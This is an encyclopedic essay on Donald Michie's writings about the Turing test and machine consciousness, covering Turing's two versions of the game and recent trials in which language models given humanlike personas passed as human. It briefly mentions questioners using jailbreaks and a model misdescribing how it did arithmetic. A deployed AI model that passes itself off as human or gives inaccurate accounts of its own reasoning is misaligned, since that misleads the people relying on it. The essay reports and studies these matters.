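# Donald Michie on the Turing test, machine consciousness and conversational agents

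## Turing's imitation game and Michie's two versions of it

The Turing test is a way of judging whether a machine can think. A human questioner converses in text with a machine and a person, and tries to work out which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game". Donald Michie (1923–2007), a British researcher in artificial intelligence who had known Turing during the Second World War, returned to the game late in life and wrote about what winning it would and would not prove about a machine. With the computer scientist Claude Sammut, he also built Sophie, a program that could hold a typed conversation.

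Michie won a classics scholarship to Oxford but spent 1942 to 1945 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Curriculum Vitae* for him, his interest in machine intelligence began there, in talks with Turing. He also worked out an extension to the logic of Colossus, the electronic machine the codebreakers used to find the daily patterns of a German cipher. After the war he turned to biology, took a doctorate in mammalian genetics and came to Edinburgh in 1958 as a lecturer in surgical science. He began experimenting with machine learning in 1960, and by 1967 he held a personal chair of machine intelligence. He recalled in an interview in *AI in the UK* (Wheeler and Michie, 2001) that he moved to Glasgow in 1984 and co-founded the Turing Institute, a research centre funded by subscriptions and by contracts from companies and government.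 By 2001 he was an adjunct professor at Sammut's university, the University of New South Wales in Sydney. He died in a car crash in July 2007.

### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions them both and then has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help. Replies are typed so that tone of voice doesn't help the interrogator, and Turing thought a teleprinter link between two rooms would be ideal. He then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Turing offered this as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to deserve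 discussion.

In the form most people now have in mind, the hidden players are a machine and a person of either sex. The questioner sees only their typed answers, because Turing saw no point in marking a machine down for its looks, just as he saw none in marking a man down for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questioner can ask about almost any subject but cannot demand a practical demonstration.

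The machine is allowed to lie in Turing's game. In one of his specimen exchanges, the questioner asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the hidden player declines, saying it never could write poetry. In another, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error, but the philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, describes a long pause followed by a plausible mistake as a fair way for a machine to hide its speed and accuracy.

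Copeland also insists that Turing was offering a criterion for thinking, not a definition. Turing himself raised the possibility that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. Such a machine could lose the game. On this reading, winning is good enough evidence that a machine thinks, but losing doesn't show that it can't.

Turing added a forecast to the rules. In about fifty years, he believed, computers with a storage capacity of about a thousand million binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a right identification after five minutes of questioning. (That much storage is about 125 megabytes, some six thousand times the figure he gave for the computer then running at Manchester.)

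Suppose questioners judge 100 pairs of conversations, one in each pair with the machine and the other with a person. If they spot the machine in 70 pairs and mistake it for the human in the other 30, the machine only just meets Turing's forecast, even though they were right more than twice as often as they were wrong. Questioners who tossed a coin would be wrong in about 50 pairs.

Commentators dispute whether Turing meant these numbers as a pass mark. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he set no duration for the game and no number of rounds, and commentators score it in at least three ways. Some, including Michie, take the forecast as the rule, so that the machine passes if questioners are wrong at least 30 times in 100 after five minutes. Others require the machine to do better than chance at passing for the human. A third group compares the machine's results with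 those of the man who pretends to be a woman in the original game. If questioners mistook the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100, the machine's target would also be 40. Copeland favours this last reading, and Turing's wording supports it, since "as often" compares one game with another and sets no fixed percentage.

### The broadcast of 1952

Turing described the game again in a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), which the BBC recorded on 10 January 1952 and broadcast on the Third Programme on 14 and 23 January. Max Newman was the mathematician who had recruited Michie to his codebreaking section at Bletchley and had later brought Turing to Manchester. The other two speakers were Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher who chaired the conversation, and Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon who was dismissive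 of the idea that machines could think. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, describes the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The four men read from a script they had revised beforehand, and the BBC estimated that about 100,000 people listened.

A jury now replaced the single interrogator, and each juror questioned one hidden player at a time instead of comparing two. Copeland notes in his summary of Turing's discussion with Braithwaite and the others that the jury had to judge "quite a number of times", and that sometimes the hidden player really was a man. Turing included real people because jurors afraid of looking foolish might otherwise answer "machine" every time without thinking. To pass, the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. Turing gave no percentage or time limit.

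Turing allowed the jurors to ask anything, and their questions did not have to be real questions, any more than a barrister's are. He also allowed the machine to use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. Newman then asked when a machine would stand any chance with "no questions barred", and Turing answered that it would be "at least 100 years".

In the same broadcast, Newman remarked that one could write a routine in an hour or two that would make the Manchester computer work out chess completely, but that the result would take thousands of millions of years. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. Four years later, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a machine could in principle win the imitation game without thinking, by looking up every reply in a vast table of ready-made answers. Copeland draws on the broadcast to reply that no actual machine could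 store and search such a table in a reasonable time, and that Turing claimed only that his test would work on machines that somebody could build.

### The weak form and the strong form

Turing's two dates appear to conflict. In 1950 he expected some kind of success by about 2000, and in 1952 he expected success no earlier than 2052. He may have lost confidence in between, but nothing else he said on the radio suggests it.

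Michie was well placed to notice the discrepancy. From 1975 to 1984 he chaired the board of the A. M. Turing Trust, which assembled the collection of papers where two typescripts of the broadcast survive. Copeland first published the text in 1999, in a volume of the *Machine Intelligence* series that Michie co-edited. In *Return of the Imitation Game*, Michie (2001) treated the two predictions as being about different tests.

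The weak form is the 1950 version, with Turing's forecast treated as the pass mark. To pass, a machine must fool the questioner at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questions. The forecast date was about 2000, which had just arrived when Michie wrote. The strong form, which he also named the Turing-Newman test, is the 1952 version, which allows any question. Its forecast date is 2052 or later, which one of the essay's referees rounded to 2050.

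Proudfoot reads the same evidence differently. She considers it a modern myth that Turing expected a machine to pass the test around the turn of the century, and takes "at least 100 years" as his one real date. Her reading is supported by the 1950 game, which was already close to unrestricted, so Newman's phrase added little to the rules. Michie's reading has the advantage of explaining why Turing specified five minutes and 70 per cent. Both accept that Turing thought fooling some people for five minutes was much easier than withstanding unlimited questioning, but they disagree about whether the easier feat should count as passing a Turing test.

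The distinction has become more useful since large language models arrived, because the weak form now has a clear result. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the human. When the programs were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent. Both results exceed Michie's threshold of 30 per cent, so Turing's forecast came true about a quarter of a century late. For comparison, Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It picked out keywords in the user's sentences and built its replies from stock patterns, often by turning a statement back into a question. The weak form's threshold is low enough that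 this program, nearly sixty years old, came within seven percentage points of it, at 23 per cent.

Researchers later ran the game in Finnish because they expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 completed games. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which is no better than guessing.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) reports an experiment that followed Turing's instructions as closely as possible and had no short time limit. Only one participant mistook the machine for the human. People needed more than five minutes to decide, and the experimenters suspect that shorter limits explain the successes elsewhere. They may be right, but their machine was GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5 and far behind the machines of 2026, so the time limit is not the only difference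 between the two experiments. The strong form is harder to settle in any case, because Turing never said how many jurors make a "considerable proportion".

### Michie's writings on the subject

The essay of 2001 came at the end of a series of papers, written over some fifteen years, in which Michie dealt with what experts and machines can put into words, then with consciousness, and finally with conversation. The main ones are these:

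- 1986: Michie (1986), in *Technology Lecture. The Superarticulacy Phenomenon in the Context of Software Manufacture*, a Royal Society lecture. "Superarticulacy" is his word for a program's ability to state the rules of a skill that human experts exercise but cannot put into words.
- 1993: "Turing's Test and Conscious Thought", in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, on how much of human thinking a test by conversation can reach. The bibliography at Philosophie.ch also lists a reprint of 1996.
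- 1994–95: "Consciousness as an Engineering Issue", in two parts, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.
- 2001: "Return of the Imitation Game", in the *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, on the two forms of the test, Turing's plan for a machine that people could teach like a child, and Sophie.

A text of the 1993 paper was in circulation at least three years earlier. In a letter to Michie, in a computer file dated 3 April 1990, John McCarthy (1990) wrote that he had just read "Turing's test and conscious thought", and gave his own opinion about consciousness in machines. That day a conference for the fortieth anniversary of Turing's paper opened at the University of Sussex. The announcement by Sloman (1990), *Turing 1990 Colloquium, 3-6 April 1990, Sussex University*, lists Michie as an invited speaker, although the programme gave his talk a different title, "Machine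 intelligence – Turing and after". The 1996 reprint appeared in the proceedings of that conference. Michie had therefore worked out his argument about conscious thought well before the 1952 script was in print, and about a decade before he divided the test in two.

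## What the test leaves out: Michie on conscious and unconscious thought

In "Turing's Test and Conscious Thought", the paper that McCarthy read in 1990, Michie was more concerned with human thinking that the questioner in the imitation game can't observe. Most critics of the game have asked whether a machine could win it without thinking. According to the abstract of the 1993 version, the test relies entirely on verbal responses and so misses some important components of human thinking. Michie concluded that the test would have to be substantially extended to cover them.

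### Skills that people cannot explain

Turing put a good deal of trust in asking for reasons. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman point out in *Turing Test* that he believed questioning could show whether someone had understood a thing or "learnt it parrot fashion". His example was an oral examination on a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. A candidate who had only memorised the poem might not have found that answer.

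This works because people who read sonnets can learn the rules of metre and state them. Many other skills are different, and Michie used an example from the linguist Morris Halle, the rules for pronouncing English plurals. In writing, most plurals end in -s or -es, but speakers have three endings to choose from:

- After a hissing or buzzing sound, as in "bus", "wish" or "judge", they add a syllable that sounds like "iz".
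- After any other voiceless consonant (one made without vibrating the vocal cords, as in "cap" or "book"), they add an "s" sound.
- After everything else, as in "dog" or "day", they add a "z" sound.

English speakers form the plurals of invented words correctly, so they can't simply have memorised the plural of each word. Given the made-up nouns "trup", "vib" and "gratch", they will say "trups" with an "s" sound, "vibs" with a "z" sound and "gratches" with an extra syllable. The rule even extends to sounds that English lacks. People who pronounce the composer's name Bach in the German way, with a voiceless scrape at the end, add an "s" sound to make it plural.

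Hardly any of these speakers could tell a questioner how they did it. Some would say that it just sounds right. Others might offer the spelling rule they learned at school, which doesn't explain how they did it. People often give such explanations in good faith. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

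A questioner in the imitation game who asks a person how they form plurals therefore learns almost nothing about the rules the person uses. Typed answers make this a little harder still, because "trups" and "vibs" end in the same letter. To see the skill at all, the questioner would have to ask for the words to be respelled as they sound.

McCarthy agreed with Michie that people's observation of their own mental processes is "very spotty", and suggested two possible reasons. The brain may do too many things in parallel for anyone to observe them all. He thought it more likely that evolution happened not to produce some feasible kinds of introspection, in which case programmers had every reason to build them into machines. But he was unimpressed by the example of plurals, and wrote that noticing Halle's rules was "a frill as far as intelligence goes".

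He was probably right about plurals. Children speak fluently without knowing the rules, and learning the rules would not improve their speech. The ability to state the rules is harder to call unnecessary when somebody has to teach a skill, check it or hand it over to a machine, and Michie had spent much of the 1980s on that problem.

### Programs that can state the rules

The problem came from expert systems, programs that give advice in a specialised field by applying rules taken from human specialists. Their builders found that specialists could consistently make good decisions but could not state the rules behind them. Michie favoured computer induction, in which the specialist supplies example cases with the right decision for each, and a program searches for rules that reproduce those decisions.

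Suppose a chess expert labels several hundred endgame positions as won or not won. The program finds the feature that best separates the two groups, splits the examples on that feature, and repeats the process within each part. This produces a tree of simple questions. Anyone can read a path through the tree as a rule, even though the expert never stated one. Michie called this superarticulacy in his 1986 lecture.

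His *List of Publications* shows that he pursued the idea for several years. In 1986 he and A. Shapiro described a "self-commenting facility" for chess endgame knowledge that a program had induced from examples. In 1990 he wrote about getting machine-executable skills from "silent" brains. "Learning to Fly" (1992), which he wrote with Sammut and two others, applied induction to records of people flying a simulated aircraft, which pilots do too quickly to describe as they go.

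If the questioner in the imitation game asks a superarticulate machine how it forms plurals and it replies with all three of Halle's rules, the questioner will suspect that it is a machine, though a linguist could give the same answer. The machine could avoid suspicion by lying, just as Turing's hidden player could pause and then give a wrong sum. Saygin and colleagues don't think such tricks do much harm in arithmetic, since programmers can always remove them after the test, and the same would be true here. Still, a builder who wanted to win would have to teach the machine to hide the ability that made it useful.

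Whether stating the rule shows more understanding depends on where the statement comes from. An induced program of the 1980s printed the same rule it followed, so its explanation of its own decision had to be accurate, though it might still be wrong about the expert, whose brain could reach the same decisions in a different way. This gave the program an advantage over the human speaker, who has the skill but can't describe it. A machine that copied Halle's rules from a textbook but formed its plurals in some other way would not have this advantage.

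Large language models can be in much the same position as Michie's human speaker. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out that it must end in 5, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a particular concept into a running model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting, and hardly ever reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) had more success with decisions.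 They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between options such as apartments according to hidden numerical weights for features like quiet and natural light. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately, although no training text had stated them, and its reports improved with practice. Superarticulacy is therefore possible in these systems, but fluent explanation is poor evidence of it.

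Michie had wanted to make accurate explanation part of a program's design. In *Machine Intelligibility and the Duality Principle* (1996), he and Stephen Muggleton proposed that any software people interact with should have a lower layer that carries out the program's tasks and an upper layer that holds its knowledge as statements. People could query these statements at length while the program was running, and the software could easily turn them into ordinary language.

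### French's test for seagulls

The psychologist Robert French also wrote about unconscious thought, though he thought the ordinary test probed it too thoroughly. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepted that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but objected that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future unless it had experienced the world as people do.

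He called a question "subcognitive" if its answer reveals the network of associations below awareness. A questioner can try such questions on a sample of people the day before the game. She then asks both hidden players the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

One of French's examples relies on timing. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". To imitate this, a machine would need to know how strongly people associate each concept with every other. French thought it could hardly learn this without living a human life. People learn by baking cakes, for instance, to associate breaking the eggs with mixing them with the flour, and both with the oven, in that order.

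Because someone might object that reaction times have little to do with intelligence, French also offered questions that look ordinary. He would ask how plausible "Flugblogs" is, from 0 to 10, as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear. "Flugblogs" is an awful name for a cereal because readers unconsciously associate it with "ugly", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" also contains "ugly", but its associations with "snugly" and "cuddly" are stronger. He suggested similar ratings for real things, such as dry leaves as hiding places or pens as weapons. He saw no way to ban these questions without also banning the ones that make the test worth having, since judging how one thing resembles another is a large part of intelligence.

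French illustrated his conclusion by imagining an island where seagulls are the only flying animals anyone knows. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify that something flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats would fail. The philosophers' test is for flying like a seagull from that island, and French thought the Turing test was likewise a test for human intelligence, not for intelligence in general.

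Readers have often discussed Michie and French together. *Guided Turing*, a 1997 Times Higher Education review of the book that reprinted Michie's paper, noted that both discussed how the test might draw out the "rich and subtle unconscious associations of human thought". Blay Whitby, in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, cited both for the view that the test measures things like cultural similarity instead of intelligence.

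French, however, asks people to use an unconscious skill, which they do easily, while Michie's plurals become a problem only when somebody asks for the rule. People can easily answer "What is the plural of 'trup'?", which is a question in French's style, but they cannot answer "How did you know?" This suggests that a typed conversation can reveal more unconscious thinking than Michie allows in his abstract, because the effects of that thinking show up in the answers even if its rules do not. Michie also wanted to extend the test, whereas French argued in a later paper, *Peeking Behind the Screen*, that the standard version was already too hard and too human-centred, and that nobody needed a stronger one.

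French's practical prediction has not held up well. He assumed that a machine could acquire human associations only through human experience, but people leave traces of their associations in what they write. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney answered a sample of French's rating questions with statistics from a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. Language models learn from far more text, and some have now passed five-minute versions of the test. These trials were less severe than French's version would be, because the questioners had not polled people beforehand.

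The seagull argument doesn't depend on the prediction, and it fits the superarticulate machine rather well. Like the helicopter, such a machine would fail partly because it can do something that the model for the test can't.

### Consciousness as something to build

McCarthy's letter also predicted that nobody would be able to pass even the simple form of the Turing test without "explicitly building in consciousness". He said the same of programming the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's imaginary case of a man who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. McCarthy therefore wanted researchers to take what he called the design stance and decide what kind of consciousness, including self-consciousness, an intelligent system needs.

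As a forecast, McCarthy's claim now looks wrong, at least for the five-minute game. The developers of the language models that passed it trained them to predict text and then to behave as assistants, without first working out a design for consciousness. Someone could reply that training produced the necessary self-awareness anyway, but McCarthy claimed that builders would have to put it in deliberately.

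The title of Michie's "Consciousness as an Engineering Issue" (1994–95) suggests a similar attitude. According to the abstract of a reply by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Michie concluded that the distinction between human and machine consciousness will blur as intelligent computer systems join human working groups. Michie also pointed to the growing commercial use of intelligent agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, for example by filtering information to suit the user's needs and preferences.

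"Consciousness" in that sentence could mean a function, such as keeping track of one's own reasoning and reporting on it. It could also mean a status that people attribute to their colleagues, or felt experience, such as what it is like to taste a strawberry. McCarthy was plainly writing about function, and Michie's title suggests that he was too. But his prediction about working groups is easiest to understand as one about attribution. If a program on a design team remembered who had agreed to what, admitted when it was unsure and explained its proposals, its human colleagues might well start to talk about what it noticed or forgot, and to treat it accordingly. Michie's prediction would then have come true whether or not the program felt anything.

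Turing had defended something close to this in 1950. Nobody can check directly that another person is conscious, and he observed that people avoid endless argument by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Michie's working groups would in effect extend the convention to machines. An opinion article in Forbes (2025) goes further and argues that the best use of the Turing test is to detect consciousness itself, though it concedes that most cognitive scientists and philosophers disagree. The example of plurals is a reason to be cautious about that claim, since people's own reports are an unreliable guide to how their minds work, and a machine's reports may be no better.

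### Lanier's objection to agents

Lanier accepted that people would come to treat software as a kind of person, and thought it a disaster. He thought the only difference between an "autonomous" agent and an ordinary filtering program was in the user's psychology. In *Agents of Alienation*, he wrote that people first defer to a program because they have heard that it is smart. They then begin to think of it as a person and, by comparison, of themselves as something like a computer. Eventually they keep to the tastes and habits that the software can represent. One of his examples was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, whose owners he had watched contorting themselves to make it look smart.

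Lanier applied the same reasoning to the Turing test. If questioners can no longer tell the machine from the person, the machine may have become smarter, or the people may have become "stupider". He didn't think any experiment of this kind could show which had happened.

That is too pessimistic. An experimenter can include an old program whose abilities haven't changed and see whether people have become easier to fool. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, and their participants still identified it as a machine most of the time while mistaking GPT-4.5 for a human. Without similar results from the 1960s, this doesn't rule out some decline in people's judgement, but a general decline can't explain the gap between the two programs. Lanier's point is stronger against Michie's working groups, where there is no hidden human for comparison and nobody records results. Colleagues could stop distinguishing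 machine consciousness from their own simply because they had begun to expect less of each other.

Lanier held that science might one day measure every thought and feeling in a brain and still leave felt experience unmeasured. He had even given up the word "consciousness" because, he complained, materialists had "colonized" it to mean a part of a computer that models another part and can take control. McCarthy hoped to build something close to this. Such a machine would satisfy an engineer, but it would not settle the question of experience for Lanier.

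Lanier and Michie were closer on software design than their dispute suggests. Lanier wrote that his objection would disappear if users could see and edit the profile an agent keeps of them, although he thought the program would then no longer count as an agent. Muggleton and Michie's upper layer, which people could question while the program ran, would have given users part of what Lanier wanted.

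## What passing would show, and why Michie wanted a machine that can chat

Lanier feared that a machine might pass the Turing test only because people had lowered their standards. In his 2001 essay "Return of the Imitation Game", Michie made only a modest claim for a pass. He thought that the weak form of the test determines only the point at which people must concede that a machine thinks, and that they had already begun to concede it in everyday speech.

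Besides his forecast about the game, Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". As evidence that this was happening, Michie cited a computer magazine that called a handheld device "not aware". Nobody bothers to deny that a kettle is aware, so a writer who denies it of a handheld device is already treating awareness as something a device might have.

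One phrase in a magazine is weak evidence, though, and people have long said that a car "doesn't want" to start without believing that it wants anything. Turing himself refused to let common usage decide the matter. He wrote that if it fixed the meaning of "think", a Gallup poll could settle whether machines can think, which he called absurd. The first of two anonymous referees who commented publicly on Michie's draft agreed that people ascribe mental qualities to machines, but asked whether they need to do so for the machines to be useful.

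Turing predicted that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People do now use the word this way, and companies display "Thinking" while a language model prepares an answer, but anyone who seriously says that the model is thinking can still expect an argument.

### Human type and human level

Michie also held that the game tests whether a machine's thinking is of the human type but shows little about its level. One of his examples was Turing, who ignored small talk. Michie thought questioners would have taken Turing for the machine, although few people could match his thinking.

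His other example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Deep Blue played at human level, but it never showed that it could comment on its games. A grandmaster can usually explain what she was planning, which moves worried her and where her opponent went wrong, but Deep Blue would have given no answer if asked why it had given up a pawn. Michie would have noticed this difference because he had spent years on programs that could state their own rules.

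Turing had made a similar point in reverse. He wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Nobody would conclude from this that the man couldn't think.

Michie's distinction is clearest in these examples, where the players all fail, and less clear when a machine passes. To pass under unlimited questioning about sonnets, arithmetic and chess, a machine would have to do about as well as an ordinary person at whatever the jurors asked. A pass in the strong form would therefore be evidence of level as well as type, although only up to the level of the people the machine was imitating. A pass in the weak form provides almost no such evidence, because a questioner can check so little in five minutes.

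### The child machine

Turing had suggested that, instead of trying to program an adult mind, researchers should build something like a child's mind and educate it. Michie divided this plan for a child machine into three stages:

- Accumulate a varied stock of tools with which a machine can acquire knowledge. Programs that induce rules from examples are tools of this kind.
- Integrate the tools into a "person" that understands enough language for people to teach it, both by example and by explanation.
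- Educate that person across a broad range of subjects.

In 2001 Michie thought that the stage of accumulating tools did "not look in too bad shape", but integration was unfinished. The referee saw Sophie as a contribution to integration, which had to be finished before education could begin.

The referee was less optimistic about all three. The referee objected that a machine needs a great deal of knowledge before it can acquire more, and that even Doug Lenat, who had been leading a project since 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, might not have felt ready. The referee called integration "a pretty tall order", doubted that Sophie understood enough language for anyone to educate it, and asked whether Michie had detailed plans for going further.

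Later events support the referee on the first of these points. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples or a written instruction, which is roughly what Michie meant by teaching by example and by precept. But they can do this only because their developers first trained them on an enormous quantity of text, and the tools of 2001 had nothing comparable to build on. Lenat's route did not produce this ability either, since nobody entered most of the models' knowledge by hand.

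Michie also wanted to change the purpose of the grown-up machine. Turing had hoped that machines would eventually compete with men "in all purely intellectual fields", and Michie proposed that they should co-operate with men and women in those fields too. The referee read the draft as replacing Turing's goal and thought this "a bit like trying to steal the show". He or she considered co-operation a worthy goal that might turn out to be the best route to Turing's, but thought it should stand beside competition.

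The two goals call for different machines, since one that competes in the imitation game has to hide abilities that a colleague would want it to use. The referee's wording seems better because a machine could achieve either goal without the other. Others have since shared Michie's complaint about imitation. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge centre for research on human-inspired AI, describes an article in *Science* that argues against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person.

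### Why a pupil should be able to chat

Turing didn't expect rewards and punishments to be enough to educate the machine. Proudfoot (2017) describes his P-type machine, which had one input for pleasure and another for pain. The teacher was to send pain when the machine behaved wrongly and pleasure when it did particularly well, so that wrong behaviour would become rare. But Turing joked that a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would "feel very sore indeed". The poem has 40 lines and roughly a thousand letters, so even a clever child who halved the alphabet with each question would need nearly five questions a letter, or almost 5,000 in all.

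A teacher who can talk to the pupil avoids this. Michie argued that teaching also needs rapport, the feeling of being in touch with one's partner, and that rapport needs chat. By chat he meant something looser than discussion. In his abstract he described it as an "associative exchange of mental images", in which people keep to what is relevant but have no time to reason anything out, so they build their replies from stock lines. Someone who is selling, teaching or asking for facts has a goal, but is always ready to set it aside for a while and chat if rapport begins to fail.

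He compared chat with level flight in aerobatics. Spectators come for the loops and rolls, but pilots start them from level flight and go back to it afterwards. In the same way, a tutor who sees a pupil losing interest in fractions might ask about last night's football, then return to fractions once the pupil is listening again.

The referee agreed that chat was probably necessary for the strong form but didn't think it was "anywhere near sufficient", and suspected that Michie emphasized it because Sophie could do it. The referee described having a system always ready to fall back on chat as "putting the cart before the horse". The comparison with flying supports the referee's view more than Michie's, because every aerobatic pilot can fly level but most pilots who can fly level can't do a loop.

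Michie also relied on a comparison with autistic children, whose difficulty with rapport he thought made them harder to teach. Later research contradicts much of this. In 2020 the psychologist Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along chains of eight. Chains of autistic adults kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic adults, and only mixed chains lost more. In a larger experiment they published in 2025, the mixed chains did no worse than the others. Many autistic people find small talk with non-autistic people difficult, but these results suggest that the difficulty often comes from a poor match between the two people, and that it need not stop one from learning from the other. However, the participants were adults, and nobody was teaching them a school subject.

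Turing is a difficult case for the claim that rapport needs chat. He ignored small talk, yet Michie's interest in machine intelligence began in conversations with him at Bletchley. Two people absorbed in a problem can apparently build rapport without small talk.

Whether teaching a machine needs rapport depends on who the teacher is. People who rate language models' answers for a living help to train the models, and they can do it with or without rapport. An unpaid volunteer explaining something to a machine for an hour will probably give up if the conversation is tedious. Michie's argument is good advice for people designing a machine that has to keep its teachers willing, but it doesn't show that machines can't learn without chat.

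### What recent trials found

Language models have since let researchers see what questioners in the imitation game respond to. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had each participant talk for five minutes with one partner, a person or a program. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and ELIZA 22 per cent. The researchers had told GPT-4 to be "young and kind of sassy" and bad at maths. Temtsin and colleagues compare this with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose makers in 2014 presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would forgive its mistakes.

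A questioner who talks to only one partner has to compare it with an imagined human. In the three-player game, the questioner can compare the machine with a real one, which makes the machine's task harder. Jones and Bergen (2026) give the full results of their five-minute experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. In some, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the questioner that it was human. In others, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often questioners picked each program as the human.

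| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's result. Whether the models needed it to pass depends on the pass mark. Jones and Bergen required questioners to do no better than chance, and by that standard the models passed reliably only with the persona. By Michie's mark of 30 per cent, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 passed overall without it, although both fell just short with the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen don't think the persona spoils the result, because every program needs instructions and ELIZA consisted of little else. However, they had chosen it as the best of five prompts in an earlier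 trial, so the results with the persona reflect careful preparation.

This is close to a direct test of Michie's distinction between type and level. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with or without the persona. The persona changed its manner, and questioners took it for a person twice as often. Michie had also written that a convincing agent needs a "profile", with an age, a job, friends and hobbies, and a consistent personality with likes, fears and superstitions. The persona was a short profile of this sort.

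The questioners' behaviour supports this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the best signs that a player was human. In UC San Diego's announcement of the results, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

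Chat did not help the questioners much, however. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the models had learned from so much writing about them. Questioners did best when they typed something strange or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make the model abandon its instructions. Chat, which Michie saw in 2001 as a neglected skill that machines still had to acquire, was one of the easiest parts of the game for the models of 2025.

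Bergen added that the models could appear human but seemed less able to work out for themselves how to do so. That may already be out of date. In the Finnish experiment reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, judges did no better than guessing. The researchers had given ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human players received and asked it to write its own instructions. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but when they judged by language they were wrong more often than right.

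### Longer games and the strong form

Several critics have objected to the time limit. In the online game "Human or Not?", more than 1.5 million people talked for two minutes with a person or a program and then guessed which it was. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* that such short exchanges can show only that a machine passes "a very simple version" of the test.

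Jones and Bergen therefore ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each, with 205 participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Questioners picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Both language models had the persona, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without it.

The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions on average while also answering someone else's.

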